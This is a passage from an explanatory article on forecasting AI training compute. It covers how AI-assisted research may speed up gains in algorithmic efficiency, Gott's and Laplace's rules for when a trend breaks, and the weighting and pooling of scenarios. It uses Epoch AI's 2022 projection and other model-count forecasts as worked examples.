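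Effective compute had been growing 15 times a year, so doubling that pace on a logarithmic scale would mean growth of 225 times a year. If compute still contributed a factor of 5, efficiency would have to grow 45 times a year instead of 3. Under the lower estimate, an acceleration of 1.4 times, efficiency would have to grow about 9 times a year. Because 45 is so far above previous estimates, the lower estimate seems a safer basis for a forecast until Anthropic or another developer publishes direct measurements.

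Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, also estimated how much AI must be helping researchers. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, progress depends on the square root of each, so efficiency needs 4 to 9 times as much labour to grow 2 to 3 times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, which raises the labour needed. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now speeds up researchers' work tenfold, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report.

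Kwa (2026), also of METR, looked at how much code Anthropic's contributors merged per day, which was 8 times as much in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

The main objection in Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) is that a company whose researchers work faster has a strong reason to give them more chips. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. Doubling both inputs doubles progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. Tadepalli therefore puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. METR's finding about training compute does not settle this, because a company can expand its experiments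 without growing its training runs any faster.

If Tadepalli is right, automated research makes efficiency less dependent on compute, but still dependent on it. AI systems that do research need chips to run on, so a shortage would limit how many could run as well as their experiments. Epoch AI, however, considers it "quite plausible" that fully automated AI research would produce very rapid gains, and does not think the known bottlenecks are clearly strong enough to prevent them. The evidence so far supports a real but uncertain upward break in the trend at one company, while compute was still growing fast. Nobody has yet observed automated research making up for a compute slowdown.

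### Why the two series need a joint forecast

Effective compute multiplies the two series, so their logarithmic growth rates add. If the uncertainty about those rates has standard deviations σ_C for compute and σ_A for efficiency, and ρ is the correlation between them, the standard deviation of the sum is

√(σ_C² + σ_A² + 2ρσ_Cσ_A)

Suppose the growth rates of compute and algorithmic efficiency are each uncertain by 0.2 OOM a year. After five years, the uncertainty about effective compute is 1.4 OOM if the two rates are independent and 1.9 OOM if their correlation is 0.8. If experiments are the bottleneck for algorithmic progress, a compute slowdown makes fast efficiency growth less likely, so assuming independence overstates the chance that fast efficiency growth will offset slow compute growth.

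A negative correlation would narrow the range instead. It could arise if companies short of chips put more effort into efficiency and AI made that effort productive. A positive correlation has more support at present, since the same investors pay for chips, experiments and researchers.

A single correlation cannot describe an upward break well, however, so the table shows separately, for a few cases, how many years effective compute takes to grow a thousandfold. In the first case, efficiency follows compute with the ratio of 0.68 and no delay. In the last, automated research keeps efficiency growing ninefold a year whatever happens to compute.

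| Growth of training compute | Efficiency follows compute | Efficiency stays at 3 times a year | Efficiency rises to 9 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.8 years |
| 2.5 times a year | 4.5 years | 3.4 years | 2.2 years |
| Doubling every 20 months | 9.9 years | 4.6 years | 2.6 years |

Varying compute while holding the efficiency trend fixed gives a range of 2.6 to 4.6 years. Allowing for both kinds of efficiency break widens it to between 1.8 and 9.9 years. Adding independent random error to the efficiency rate would also widen the first range, but a sharp efficiency slowdown would then have the same probability in the forecast whether or not compute had slowed.

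## What does a trend's own history say about when it will break?

A forecaster has to know a good deal about chips, power and budgets to estimate when a limit will bind. An easier approach uses only the trend's past. A simple formula uses the trend's age to estimate the probability that it will break, and a series with several earlier breaks also gives some idea of their frequency and size.

### The argument from age

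In 1969 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) quotes his reasoning. Gott assumed that he was visiting at a random point in the Wall's life, so there was a 50% chance that his visit was in the middle half of that life. At the start of the middle half, the Wall's remaining life would be three times its age, and at the end it would be a third of its age. He therefore gave the Wall a 50% chance of lasting between 2.7 and 24 more years. It came down 20 years after his visit.

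The same reasoning works for any period. If a trend has lasted a years and will last T years in total, the fraction already past is a/T. The trend lasts at least t more years if that fraction is no larger than a/(a + t). If all fractions between 0 and 1 are equally likely, then

P(no break in the next t years) = a / (a + t)

Gott's usual 95% interval for how much longer something will last runs from 1/39 to 39 times its present age. For a seven-year-old trend, that is from about two months to 273 years.

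The formula is one version of Lindy's law, the idea that the longer something has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. Ord (2023) points out in *The Lindy Effect* that people use the name for two incompatible rules. One is Gott's formula, in which the median remaining life equals the present age. In the other, the mean remaining life equals the present age a, and the chance of lasting t more years is (a/(a + t))². Gott's formula gives so much probability to extremely long lives that its mean is infinite.

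Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, applied Lindy's law to AI in his May 2026 essay on the failed logistic fit to METR's time horizon. He counted the scaling era from 2019, a starting date he called somewhat arbitrary, so the trend was seven years old. Under the formula he used, the chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. Alexander wrote that the trend might continue for another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median under that formula. A version of the law in which seven years is the average gives a 40% chance of an end within two years.

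Laplace's rule of succession, which is two centuries old, leads to the same formula. After *n* trials without an event, the rule gives a 1/(*n* + 2) chance that the event happens in the next trial. For a trend, it is hard to decide what counts as a trial. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of a region with no earthquake for ten years. The chance of another decade without one is 67% if the decade is a single trial and 52% if each year is a trial. As the trials get shorter, this chance approaches 50%, and the chance of going *t* more years without an earthquake after *a* years without one approaches *a*/(*a* + *t*).

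This derivation needs no assumption about when the observer arrived, but it in effect adds one imaginary event to the record. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule therefore predicts events too soon when there is good reason to expect a long wait. They also advise against using it to forecast a period much longer than the record.

### When did the trend begin?

The answer depends heavily on the starting date. The table uses rounded ages at the end of 2026.

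| Start of the count | Age | Break within 2 years | Break within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth in training compute, 2010 | 16 years | 11% | 24% |
| Alexander's scaling era, 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 42% |
| Epoch AI's series for frontier language models, 2020 | 6 years | 25% | 45% |
| Slower growth in chip sales, start of 2024 | 3 years | 40% | 63% |

Two years is about the time left until October 2028, when growth of 5 times a year from Grok 4 would reach 10^29 FLOP.

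The 2020 starting date for training compute is only where one of Epoch AI's series begins; growth is not known to have changed that year. The growth rate since 2010 is similar, so 16 years is the better-supported age for the trend, and the chance of a break is closer to 11% than to 25%. Counting from the start of a dataset rather than the start of the trend makes the trend look younger, and therefore more likely to break, than it is.

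A different problem with recently discovered trends is that observers do not come across them at a random time. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, says he would not use his formula at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests have come to see its beginning. Analysts likewise wrote about the slowdown in chip sales because it was new.

The formula also counts speed-ups as breaks, such as the one in training compute around 2010. If a speed-up and a slowdown are equally likely, Alexander's 22% includes only an 11% chance of a slowdown.

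### Falling, constant and rising hazard rates

The hazard rate is the probability per year that a trend breaks, given that it has not broken yet. Under Gott's rule it is 1/a, which is 14% a year for a seven-year-old trend and half that for a 14-year-old one. Caves treats this as one case of a more general formula:

hazard rate = (1/a) · (a/τ)^β

Here τ is a time scale typical of the process. With β = 0, the time scale drops out and the result is Gott's rule. With β = 1, the hazard rate is constant, as it is for a radioactive atom. With β = 2, the hazard rate rises in proportion to age. The table compares the three cases for a seven-year-old trend, with τ set to seven years so that all start with the same hazard rate.

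| Hazard rate | Break within 2 years | Break within 7 years | Median wait | Break within 2 years, if the trend reaches age 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (Gott's rule) | 22% | 50% | 7 years | 13% |
| Constant | 25% | 63% | 4.9 years | 25% |
| Rising with age | 28% | 78% | 3.8 years | 46% |

Once the present hazard rate is fixed, the choice among the three models hardly affects a forecast for the next two years. Only Gott's rule derives that rate from the trend's age, so a forecaster using either of the other models has to find it some other way.

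A constant hazard rate can still produce Lindy's law if the forecaster does not know the rate. Suppose it is either 5% or 30% a year, with equal probability at first. Seven years without a break are much more likely at the lower rate, so the probability of the 5% rate rises from 50% to 85%, and the expected hazard rate falls from 17.5% to about 9%. The expected rate falls because the forecaster has learned that the trend was probably sturdy from the start, not because the trend has become sturdier. Ord shows that if all rates between zero and some maximum are equally likely, the chance of survival eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, as in Gott's rule.

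The same holds, with a steeper decline, when the hazard rate rises as a power of age and only its scale is unknown. It does not hold if the hazard rate rises exponentially, as it does for people in later life. Age also stops being useful evidence in the long run if the hazard rate is known to exceed some minimum.

A trend that uses up a finite stock is the clearest case of a rising hazard rate, meaning that the longer the trend lasts, the more likely it is to break soon. Suppose compute grows by 0.7 OOM a year and will hit a ceiling that is equally likely to be anywhere within the next 4 OOM. The chance of reaching it within two years is 35%. If two years pass without a break, only 2.6 OOM remain, and the chance for the following two years is 54%.

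But the forecaster has to know roughly how large the stock is. Sandberg and colleagues describe how the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Many others have since predicted an imminent peak, but production has kept growing. Knowing that oil is finite didn't help them much in predicting when production would peak.

### Learning from earlier breaks

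If a series has broken several times, its age is only part of the evidence. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2006, use past breaks to estimate both the frequency and the size of future ones. They divide the series into regimes, the stretches between breaks. After n periods in the current regime, the expected chance of a break in the next period is

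(s + 1) / (r + s + n + 1)

where r and s reflect how long regimes usually last. As in Laplace's rule, the chance falls as the regime gets older, but earlier regimes help to set its level.

To model the size of a break, they assume that the parameters of every regime, including future ones, are drawn from one common distribution. If past regimes were similar, the next one will probably resemble them, and if they differed widely, the forecast after a break is very uncertain. The final forecast averages over all possible numbers and dates of future breaks, weighted by their probabilities.

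They tested the method on monthly interest rates for US Treasury bills and found six breaks between 1947 and 1997. The last regime had lasted about 101 months. With their average estimates of r and s, its chance of ending was about 1.4% a month, half the 2.8% for a regime that had just begun. Forecasts for the next five years had a typical error of 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.0 or more for three conventional methods that ignored future breaks. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because all 60 monthly forecasts started from December 1997 and interest rates happened to fall sharply after 2000.

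Training compute offers far less to learn from because it has only one clear break. It grew by 0.17 OOM a year before 2010 and 0.63 afterwards. If a forecaster treats these two growth rates as draws from a normal distribution and knows nothing else about it, the 95% interval for the next rate runs from −4.7 to 5.5 OOM a year. Seven growth regimes with the same spread, as many as in the Treasury bill data, would narrow the interval to about 0.9 OOM a year either side of the average. With only two, the forecaster has to rely mostly on the prior to make the forecast precise enough to use.

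The middle of the interval is 0.4 OOM a year, or 2.5x growth a year. A forecaster using this method would therefore expect the next break to be a slowdown, whereas in Prophet a speedup and a slowdown are equally likely. But that expectation comes entirely from the years before 2010, when nobody was spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run.

The frequency of breaks is equally hard to estimate. Sevilla and Erdil extend their formula to a record of fixed length with S past events. The chance of no event in the next t years is then (1 + t/a)^−(S + 1), where a is now the length of the whole record. One break in the 74 years since 1952 gives a 5% chance of another within two years. Counting the doubtful break of late 2015 as well raises the chance to 8%. Both estimates are below the 11% based on age since 2010, because they include the 58 unbroken years before 2010, when the growth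 of compute had different causes.

### Caves's objection

Caves, a physicist, agrees with Gott that someone who knows a process is under way, but not when it began, can reasonably treat every position in its lifetime as equally likely. But Caves argues that someone who learns the process's age should return to their prior beliefs about total lifetimes, rule out those shorter than that age, and rescale the remaining probabilities. Gott's rule would instead give a 50-year-old a one-in-three chance of living past 150.

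Gott's rule is still correct under one prior, in which the probability of a total lifetime T is proportional to 1/T². Caves shows that this prior is appropriate only when the process has no identifiable time scale.

Caves also tried to settle the matter with a bet. In 1999 he collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to members of his department and offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favor, on each of the six dogs over ten. Caves would win if the dog died before reaching twice its current age. Gott declined. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, reports that all six dogs had died and that he would have won every bet.

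Gott replied that the oldest dogs are special by definition, and that his formula applies to a dog picked at random. He expected his 95% intervals to hold for at least 22 of the 24 dogs. He also reported that the intervals had held for 94.5% of the 313 world leaders in power on the day he published the formula in 1993.

These successes are only weak evidence that any single forecast is accurate. Ord shows that if we pool people of all ages and estimate each person's remaining life as equal to their age, half the estimates will be too high and half too low, whatever the distribution of lifespans. This holds even though the estimates are far too low for babies and far too high for the old. Someone forecasting a particular trend needs an estimate that is accurate for a trend of that age.

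The best defence of the rule is more modest. Kierland and Monton (2005), in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, find problems in the details of Gott's argument but defend its central idea that greater age makes a longer future more likely in many circumstances. Alexander recommends Lindy's law only as a default for "true ignorance", and thinks the best forecasts come from understanding the process. Gott also accepts that more information can narrow the range. His formula gave Bill Clinton between 3 and 4,953 more days as US president. Adding the terms of earlier presidents and the constitutional rules narrowed this to between 226 and 2,796 days, and Clinton left office after 2,795 more days.

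### What forecasters already know about compute

The rule is a poor default for training compute, which has several identifiable time scales. Data centres take so long to build that much of the hardware for the next two years is already visible. Epoch AI's range for when training runs will stop getting longer implies roughly an 85% chance that this happens before the end of 2028. When it does, compute growth will slow mildly unless hardware growth speeds up to compensate, so a mild slowdown is much more likely than Alexander's 22% suggests.

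Over longer periods, the rule overestimates the chance that the trend will last. It gives a seven-year-old trend a 44% chance of lasting until the end of 2035, by which time a single training run would cost more than the whole world produced in 2023.

Much less is known about algorithmic efficiency. Alexander mentions two relevant open questions: how long researchers will keep finding new ways to generate training data, and why scaling laws work at all. A default for ignorance is more appropriate here, but the trend's age is also harder to establish. If the trend goes back to 2012, where the data on language models begin, the chance of a break within two years is about 13%. If reasoning models started a new trend in late 2024, the chance is 50%.

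## How are scenarios weighted into one dated forecast?

A hazard rate gives the chance that a trend will break by some date, but the date the series crosses a threshold also depends on how fast it grows after the break. In scenario weighting, a forecaster assigns probabilities to several combinations of break date and later growth rate, calculates when each path crosses the threshold, and takes the forecast from the resulting distribution of dates.

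### From weights to a date

Suppose a forecaster weights three paths to a training run of 10^29 FLOP, giving 40% to growth of 5 times a year throughout, 40% to a slowdown to 2.5 times a year in July 2027, and 20% to a slowdown to one doubling every 20 months. The paths reach 10^29 FLOP in October 2028, October 2029 and July 2032, respectively. The chance that someone has trained such a model rises to 40% in October 2028, 80% in October 2029 and 100% in July 2032. The median date is October 2029, and the chance of reaching the threshold before 2030 is 80%. The mean date is December 2029, later than the median because the slowest path reaches the threshold so late.

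It is tempting to average first and calculate one date afterwards, but this gives a different answer.

| What the forecaster averages | Resulting date |
|---|---|
| Compute on the three paths, in FLOP | March 2029 |
| Later growth rates, in OOM a year | June 2029 |
| Crossing dates | December 2029 |

The second row is half a year too early because it averages growth rates instead of the times they imply. Similarly, a driver who covers half a route at 30 km/h and half at 90 km/h averages 45 km/h, not 60, because the slow half takes most of the time. After July 2027, the three paths take 1.4, 2.5 and 5.5 years per order of magnitude (OOM), a weighted average of 2.7 years. The weighted average growth rate is 0.47 OOM a year, which implies only 2.1 years per OOM. With 0.9 OOM left to cover, the difference is about six months.

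Averaging the compute is worse. The average of the three paths reaches 10^29 FLOP by March 2029, but only because the fastest path is far above the threshold. The chance of having crossed the threshold by then is still 40%.

If the slowest path levelled off just below 10^29 FLOP instead of growing slowly, it would never reach that threshold, and the mean date would be infinite. The median would still be October 2029.

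### Why forecasters simulate

Three paths concentrate the probability on a few dates, so a fuller forecast also treats the break date as uncertain. The table gives the crossing dates for a break in July of 2026, 2027 or 2028. It includes 2026 because the record is too noisy to rule out a break that year.

| Growth after the break | Break in 2026 | Break in 2027 | Break in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
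| 2.5 times a year | July 2030 | October 2029 | January 2029 |
| Doubling every 20 months | May 2035 | July 2032 | August 2029 |

If the three break dates are equally likely, the chance of crossing before 2030 falls from 80% to 73%. The mean stays at December 2029, because an earlier break delays the crossing by as much as a later one brings it forward, but the median jumps to January 2029. With so few paths, a small change in the set-up can move the median by months, so publishing the whole distribution is safer.

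The starting level is also uncertain. An error of 0.2 OOM moves the crossing by about three months on the fastest path and 13 months on the slowest. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.2 OOM and the break is fixed in July 2027, the chance of crossing before 2030 is 67%, mainly because the middle path crosses less than three months before the deadline.

When several inputs are uncertain, having a computer draw them at random thousands of times is easier than listing every combination. Each draw gives one path, and the share of paths that cross the threshold before a given date is the probability for that date. With 10,000 paths, the sampling error of an 80% probability is 0.4 percentage points. Drawing more paths would barely improve the forecast, because the choice of weights affects it far more.

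### Epoch AI's projection of 2022

In 2022 Epoch AI used this method to project training compute as far as 2080. It assumed compute would keep doubling about every six months until a reversion date, when growth would fall back to the older pace of doubling every 20 months. It found plausible reversion dates by reworking Ryan Carey's 2018 analysis of how long rising budgets could sustain the fast trend.

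| Scenario | Time for computation to get ten times cheaper | Extra years from specialised chips | Fast trend lasts another | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | almost none | 8 years | 0.75 |
| Middle | 7 years | 3 | 12 years | 0.20 |
| Bullish | 4 years | 6 | 18 years | 0.05 |

Epoch AI treated each scenario as a distribution around its date and used the weights to mix the three into one prior for the reversion date. Using only the central dates, the average is 9.3 years, or 2031. Epoch AI then simulated 10,000 paths, each time drawing a reversion date from the prior and re-estimating both growth rates from a random resample of its historical data.

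| Year | Median compute of the largest run (FLOP) | Range | Cotra's anchors covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10^25.90 | 10^25.33 to 10^26.14 | 0 of 6 |
| 2030 | 10^28.67 | 10^26.71 to 10^29.47 | 0 of 6 |
| 2040 | 10^32.42 | 10^29.27 to 10^34.71 | 1 of 6 |
| 2050 | 10^35.26 | 10^31.78 to 10^38.86 | 3 of 6 |
| 2060 | 10^38.10 | 10^34.35 to 10^42.49 | 5 of 6 |
| 2070 | 10^40.79 | 10^36.83 to 10^45.49 | 5 of 6 |
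| 2080 | 10^43.32 | 10^39.04 to 10^48.18 | 6 of 6 |

Cotra's 2020 forecast uses six biological comparisons, called anchors, each with its own median estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI. Compute would pass the middle of these estimates, about 10^34.4 FLOP, around August 2046, with a 95% interval from June 2039 to July 2060. These dates exclude any gains from better algorithms. On the median path, the largest run would reach 10^29 FLOP in the second half of 2030.

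Epoch AI called the results projections rather than predictions, partly because it thought Moore's law might itself break down within a few decades. Growth after the reversion would then be slower than one doubling every 20 months.

### Two slips in the printed formulas

The growth rate in the simulation fades gradually from the fast rate g_DL to the slow rate g_M:

g*(t) = g_DL^w(t) · g_M^(1 − w(t))

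w(t) = exp(−(t − 2022)² / (2(R − 2022)²))

Here R is the reversion date and w is the weight on the fast rate. The slow rate is the geometric mean of the growth rate estimated from pre-2010 data and the rate implied by a 20-month doubling. Epoch AI averaged the two because it considered Moore's law too well established to rely on the noisy pre-2010 estimate alone.

At the reversion date (t = R), the formula gives w = exp(−1/2), or about 0.61, rather than the one half stated in the write-up. The weight falls to one half only after 1.18 times the stated period, so an eight-year reversion reaches its halfway point in mid-2031 instead of 2030.

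The other slip is more serious. Epoch AI gives the path itself as

C(t) = C(2022) · e^(g*·t)

where the t in the exponent counts years since 2022. This multiplies the growth rate at the end of the period by all the time that has passed, which is like working out how far a car has gone from its speed in the last minute. The correct exponent is the sum of the changing rate over the years, ∫g*(s)ds. For an eight-year reversion, the printed version gives growth of 3.0 OOM by 2030, while summing gives 4.1, about 12 times as much compute. Each fall in the rate also cancels some of the growth that has already happened. Around 2033, compute would therefore grow only 8% a year, against the 52% a year of the Moore's law trend to which it is supposed to revert.

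The published table does not seem to come from this formula. Readers can check the table against the growth that each version implies between 2030 and 2040, using doubling times of 6 and 20 months.

| Reversion after | Growth 2030–2040 as printed | Growth 2030–2040 when summed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 0.6 OOM | 2.6 OOM |
| 12 years | 1.0 OOM | 3.6 OOM |
| 18 years | 2.4 OOM | 4.6 OOM |

The published median rises by 3.75 OOM over that decade, more than the printed formula gives even in the bullish scenario. The program probably summed the rate instead. But the published median also rises by 2.8 OOM in the 2050s, where summing gives at most 2.3, so the program must have differed from the write-up in some other way too. For anyone reusing the method, the sum is a better starting point than the printed formula.

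### How the projection turned out

Grok 4 was trained with 5.0×10^26 FLOP (10^26.70), about six times the median forecast for 2025 and 3.6 times the upper bound. That nearly reaches the lower bound for 2030. Grok 3, at an estimated 4.6×10^26 FLOP, had already passed the 2025 upper bound in February 2025.

Part of this apparent miss depends on which date the forecast refers to. If the row for 2025 refers to the start of the year, the right comparison is with the largest model released by then. In Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, that is Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5.0×10^25, or 10^25.70, which is well within the range. Half a year of growth at the projected pace would then account for 0.3 of the 0.8 OOM between the median and Grok 4.

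The growth rate accounts for about another 0.3 OOM. Frontier language models' training compute has grown about 5 times a year, compared with 4 times for a six-month doubling time. Longer training runs contributed to the faster growth by getting more computation from the same chips. Epoch AI attributes about a third of past growth to them. The three scenarios covered only how quickly computation would get cheaper.

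The rest, less than 0.2 OOM, is well within the scatter of individual models around the trend. But the published range covered only uncertainty about the trend's growth rates and reversion date, so it was too narrow for a forecast of one record-breaking model. It was 0.8 OOM wide in total, while a scatter of 0.5 OOM would by itself require a 95% interval about 2 OOM wide.

A year later the projection looks much better. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un'intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) reports that the figure of almost 10^27 operations for GPT-6 Astra is based on Epoch AI's estimates. Interpolating between the rows for 2025 and 2030 gives a median of about 7×10^26 FLOP for September 2026 and an upper bound of 1.8×10^27, so Astra is close to the middle of the range. The assessment of the forecast changed twice in under two years because the record for the largest run rises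 in jumps.

None of this tests the weights, because by September 2026 the bearish and bullish scenarios differ by only about 0.13 orders of magnitude, far less than the scatter of one model. Evidence about the weights (0.75, 0.20 and 0.05) will come only in the 2030s, unless the fast trend ends early.

### Forecasting a count instead of a date

Forecasts of how many models will pass a threshold can also use weights. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 FLOP. Both ranges are 90% intervals.

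The forecast starts with an estimate of how fast the total compute used for training will grow, then divides that total among models of different sizes under several assumptions about how much goes to the largest ones. The estimated growth rate, 4.1 times a year, is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with the lower one given three times as much weight.

Averaging growth rates before calculating a date changes the forecast and hides the spread between scenarios. Over four years, growth of 3.4 times a year multiplies compute by about 134, and growth of 6.3 times a year multiplies it by about 1,575. Averaging the two rates first, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, gives a multiple of about 290, which matches neither scenario. Calculating each path separately and then applying the same weights gives an average of about 490 and preserves the range from 134 to 1,575.

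The lower estimate also depends on the world's stock of AI chips growing by a factor of 2.25 a year. Epoch AI reports that quarterly additions to that stock have grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. Scaling the lower estimate up in proportion raises it from 3.4 to 3.8 and the weighted rate from 4.1 to 4.4, so this input has held up fairly well.

Epoch AI's own count forecast, published a month later, had conservative, median and aggressive scenarios but did not weight them. Epoch AI checked two of the inputs against forecasts from 13 of its staff. It also added up the electricity that all the projected models would need and found the total for 2030 unreasonably high. It therefore lowered the assumed cost of that year's largest cluster by about a third in the median scenario, to $200 billion, and by about half in the aggressive scenario, to $1 trillion.

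Readers who want an expected number have to supply the weights themselves. The scenarios have 61, 235 and 528 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030. Weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 give an average of 265, and weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give 160. The conservative scenario combines low investment with a high concentration of compute in a few models. Epoch AI chose this combination because it gives the lowest count, and notes that the two need not occur together, so it would be wrong to read the scenario as a one-in-ten outcome.

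Releases since then are hard to compare with either forecast. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and 22 more that it could not rule out. Starting from 33, reaching 103 by the end of 2028 would take about 20 new models a year, and reaching 306 would take about 78 a year. But only nine of the 33 had high-confidence compute estimates, and eight had no numerical estimate.

Epoch AI's median forecast was 10 models above the higher threshold, 10^26 FLOP, by the start of 2026. The list from mid-2025 has only two with estimates above that level, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Grok 4 followed in July. The shortfall may be real, or it may reflect how little developers disclose. It may be at least partly real, because Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that companies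 were spending much of their compute on experiments to find the best training recipes. If so, total compute can grow as forecast while the number of very large models lags, and the weak point of a forecast of model counts is the assumed split of compute between experiments and final training runs.

### Where the weights come from

In the examples so far, the weights are mostly judgement. Epoch AI called its 2022 weights best guesses and published a notebook where readers could enter their own. Others poll staff or use forecasting tournaments, which replaces one person's judgement with an average.

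Building a scenario's weight from smaller questions is usually better than choosing it directly. For example, the 40% weight on unbroken fivefold growth until October 2028 depends partly on whether training runs will still be getting longer by then. Epoch AI's range for when they stop lengthening implies about a one-in-six chance that they will be. If they aren't, developers have to make up the loss with faster hardware growth, and the chance that they do so must be a little over one in four for the total to reach 40%. Unlike the 40% itself, that chance can be compared with chip orders and building plans.

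In the same exercise, if training runs stop lengthening in May 2027 and hardware keeps its present pace, compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year and crosses 10^29 FLOP in March 2029. None of the three paths covers this mild slowdown, although it is one of the likelier outcomes.

For the weights to add up to 100%, the scenarios must cover every case without overlapping. Scenarios can overlap when forecasters define them by cause. A power shortage and a fall in investment could each slow growth to 2.5 times a year, and both could happen together, so adding their probabilities would count that case twice. Defining scenarios by break date and later growth rate avoids this, because each path has only one combination of the two.

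The 2026 RAND review by Sarma and colleagues has examples of both problems. It sorts expert views on artificial general intelligence into three archetypes instead of averaging them:

| Archetype | Main expectation | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | Current methods suffice with more compute | Late 2020s to early 2030s |
| Paradigm shift advocates | New ideas are needed as well | Mid-2030s to 2050s or later |
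| Economic skeptics | The economy changes slowly whatever the technology does | 2040s or later for economic change |

As Sarma and colleagues point out, the third group disagrees with the others about a different question, so one person can belong to both it and the first group. Because of this overlap, the archetypes cannot be given weights that sum to one, though they work well for testing a plan. The review also describes a scenario of long stagnation as plausible but does not develop it, so weighting only the archetypes would give that scenario zero weight.

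A forecaster can reserve some probability for futures nobody has described. Reserving 10% leaves 90% for the three original paths. The chance of crossing before 2030 then ranges from 72%, if none of the undescribed futures cross in time, to 82%, if all of them do. This range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure of 80% and is only slightly less precise.

### Linear and logarithmic pooling

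The mixtures above are linear pools. If scenario i has weight wᵢ and gives probability pᵢ to an event, the combined probability is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The main alternative is the logarithmic pool, which multiplies the probabilities after raising each to the power of its weight, and then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

p ∝ p₁^w₁ · p₂^w₂ · … · pₙ^wₙ

Linear and logarithmic pools can produce very different forecasts. Suppose one forecaster expects the crossing in early 2029 and another in early 2033, each with a standard deviation of one year, and each gets a weight of one half. The linear pool has two peaks and a standard deviation of 2.2 years. The logarithmic pool has a single peak in early 2031 and a standard deviation of one year. It gives a 38% chance that the crossing falls within six months of that date, although each forecaster gave that only a 6% chance.

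The linear pool is the right choice for scenarios. Only one of them will happen, so there is no particular reason to favor a date halfway between two of them. A logarithmic pool also gives zero probability to any date that even one scenario rules out. Each of the three paths in the running example allows only a single date, so a logarithmic pool would rule out every date.

Logarithmic pooling makes more sense for combining forecasts from people who answer the same question using different evidence. If two forecasters put the chance of crossing before 2030 at 90% and 30%, the linear pool gives 60% and the logarithmic pool gives 66%, because it gives more influence to the more confident forecast. Epoch AI's choice of a linear pool in 2022 therefore suited its purpose. When several people supply the scenario weights, a forecaster may well pool their weights logarithmically and then pool the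 scenarios linearly.

### Updating the weights

New data change the weights through Bayes' rule. Each weight is multiplied by the likelihood, the probability of the data under that scenario, and the results are rescaled to sum to one:

new wᵢ = wᵢ · P(data | scenario i) / Σ wⱼ · P(data | scenario j)

Until July 2027 the three paths are identical, so any measurement of training compute is equally likely under each and can't change the weights. Measurements from a year later can, because the paths have separated by then. Suppose ten frontier models released around mid-2028 have a geometric mean training compute of 3.1×10^28 FLOP, exactly on the middle path, with a scatter of 0.5 orders of magnitude.

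| Path | Level in mid-2028 (FLOP) | Old weight | Relative likelihood | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year | 6.3×10^28 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 2.5 times a year | 3.1×10^28 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.74 |
| Doubling every 20 months | 1.9×10^28 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.14 |

The chance of crossing before 2030 rises from 80% to 86% because the data also reduce the weight on the slowest path. If the models share chips or estimation errors, ten of them provide less information than ten independent models would, and the weights should change less.

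Before the break, only indirect evidence can help, such as chip sales or investment plans, and how likely that evidence is under each path is itself a matter of judgement. A forecaster also risks counting the same fact twice. The middle path grows 2.5 times a year because chip sales have grown at that pace since 2024, so a forecaster who had those sales in mind when choosing 40% shouldn't raise the weight again because of them. News that arrived after the weights were set, such as SemiAnalysis's cuts to its spending forecasts in November and December 2026, is a fair reason to move some weight from the fastest path to the others.

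Bayes' rule cannot show that every scenario is wrong. If compute in 2028 were far below all three paths, the slowest would still get most of the weight. A forecaster should check whether the best scenario fits the data, and write a new one if it doesn't.

Sarma and colleagues recommend fixing in advance which observations will force a review. Their examples are AI systems completing weeks-long software projects on their own and AI carrying out more than half of AI research. Either would require planners to revise scenarios with long timelines. For training compute, a trigger could be a full year in which no new model is trained with at least twice the compute of the largest earlier run. Forecasters who commit to such a trigger beforehand will find it harder to explain away bad news.

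### Are the weights arbitrary?

Critics of the method say that it dresses up guesses as arithmetic. The results do depend on the weights:

| Weights (fastest, middle, slowest) | Median | Mean | Chance before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | October 2028 | June 2029 | 90% |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | October 2029 | December 2029 | 80% |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | October 2029 | September 2030 | 60% |

All three sets of weights are defensible today, but across them the mean date varies by 15 months and the chance of a crossing before 2030 varies by 30 percentage points. A planner who only needs to know whether a crossing before 2030 is more likely than not gets the same answer from every row, but the choice of weights matters to one who has to insure against the less likely outcome.

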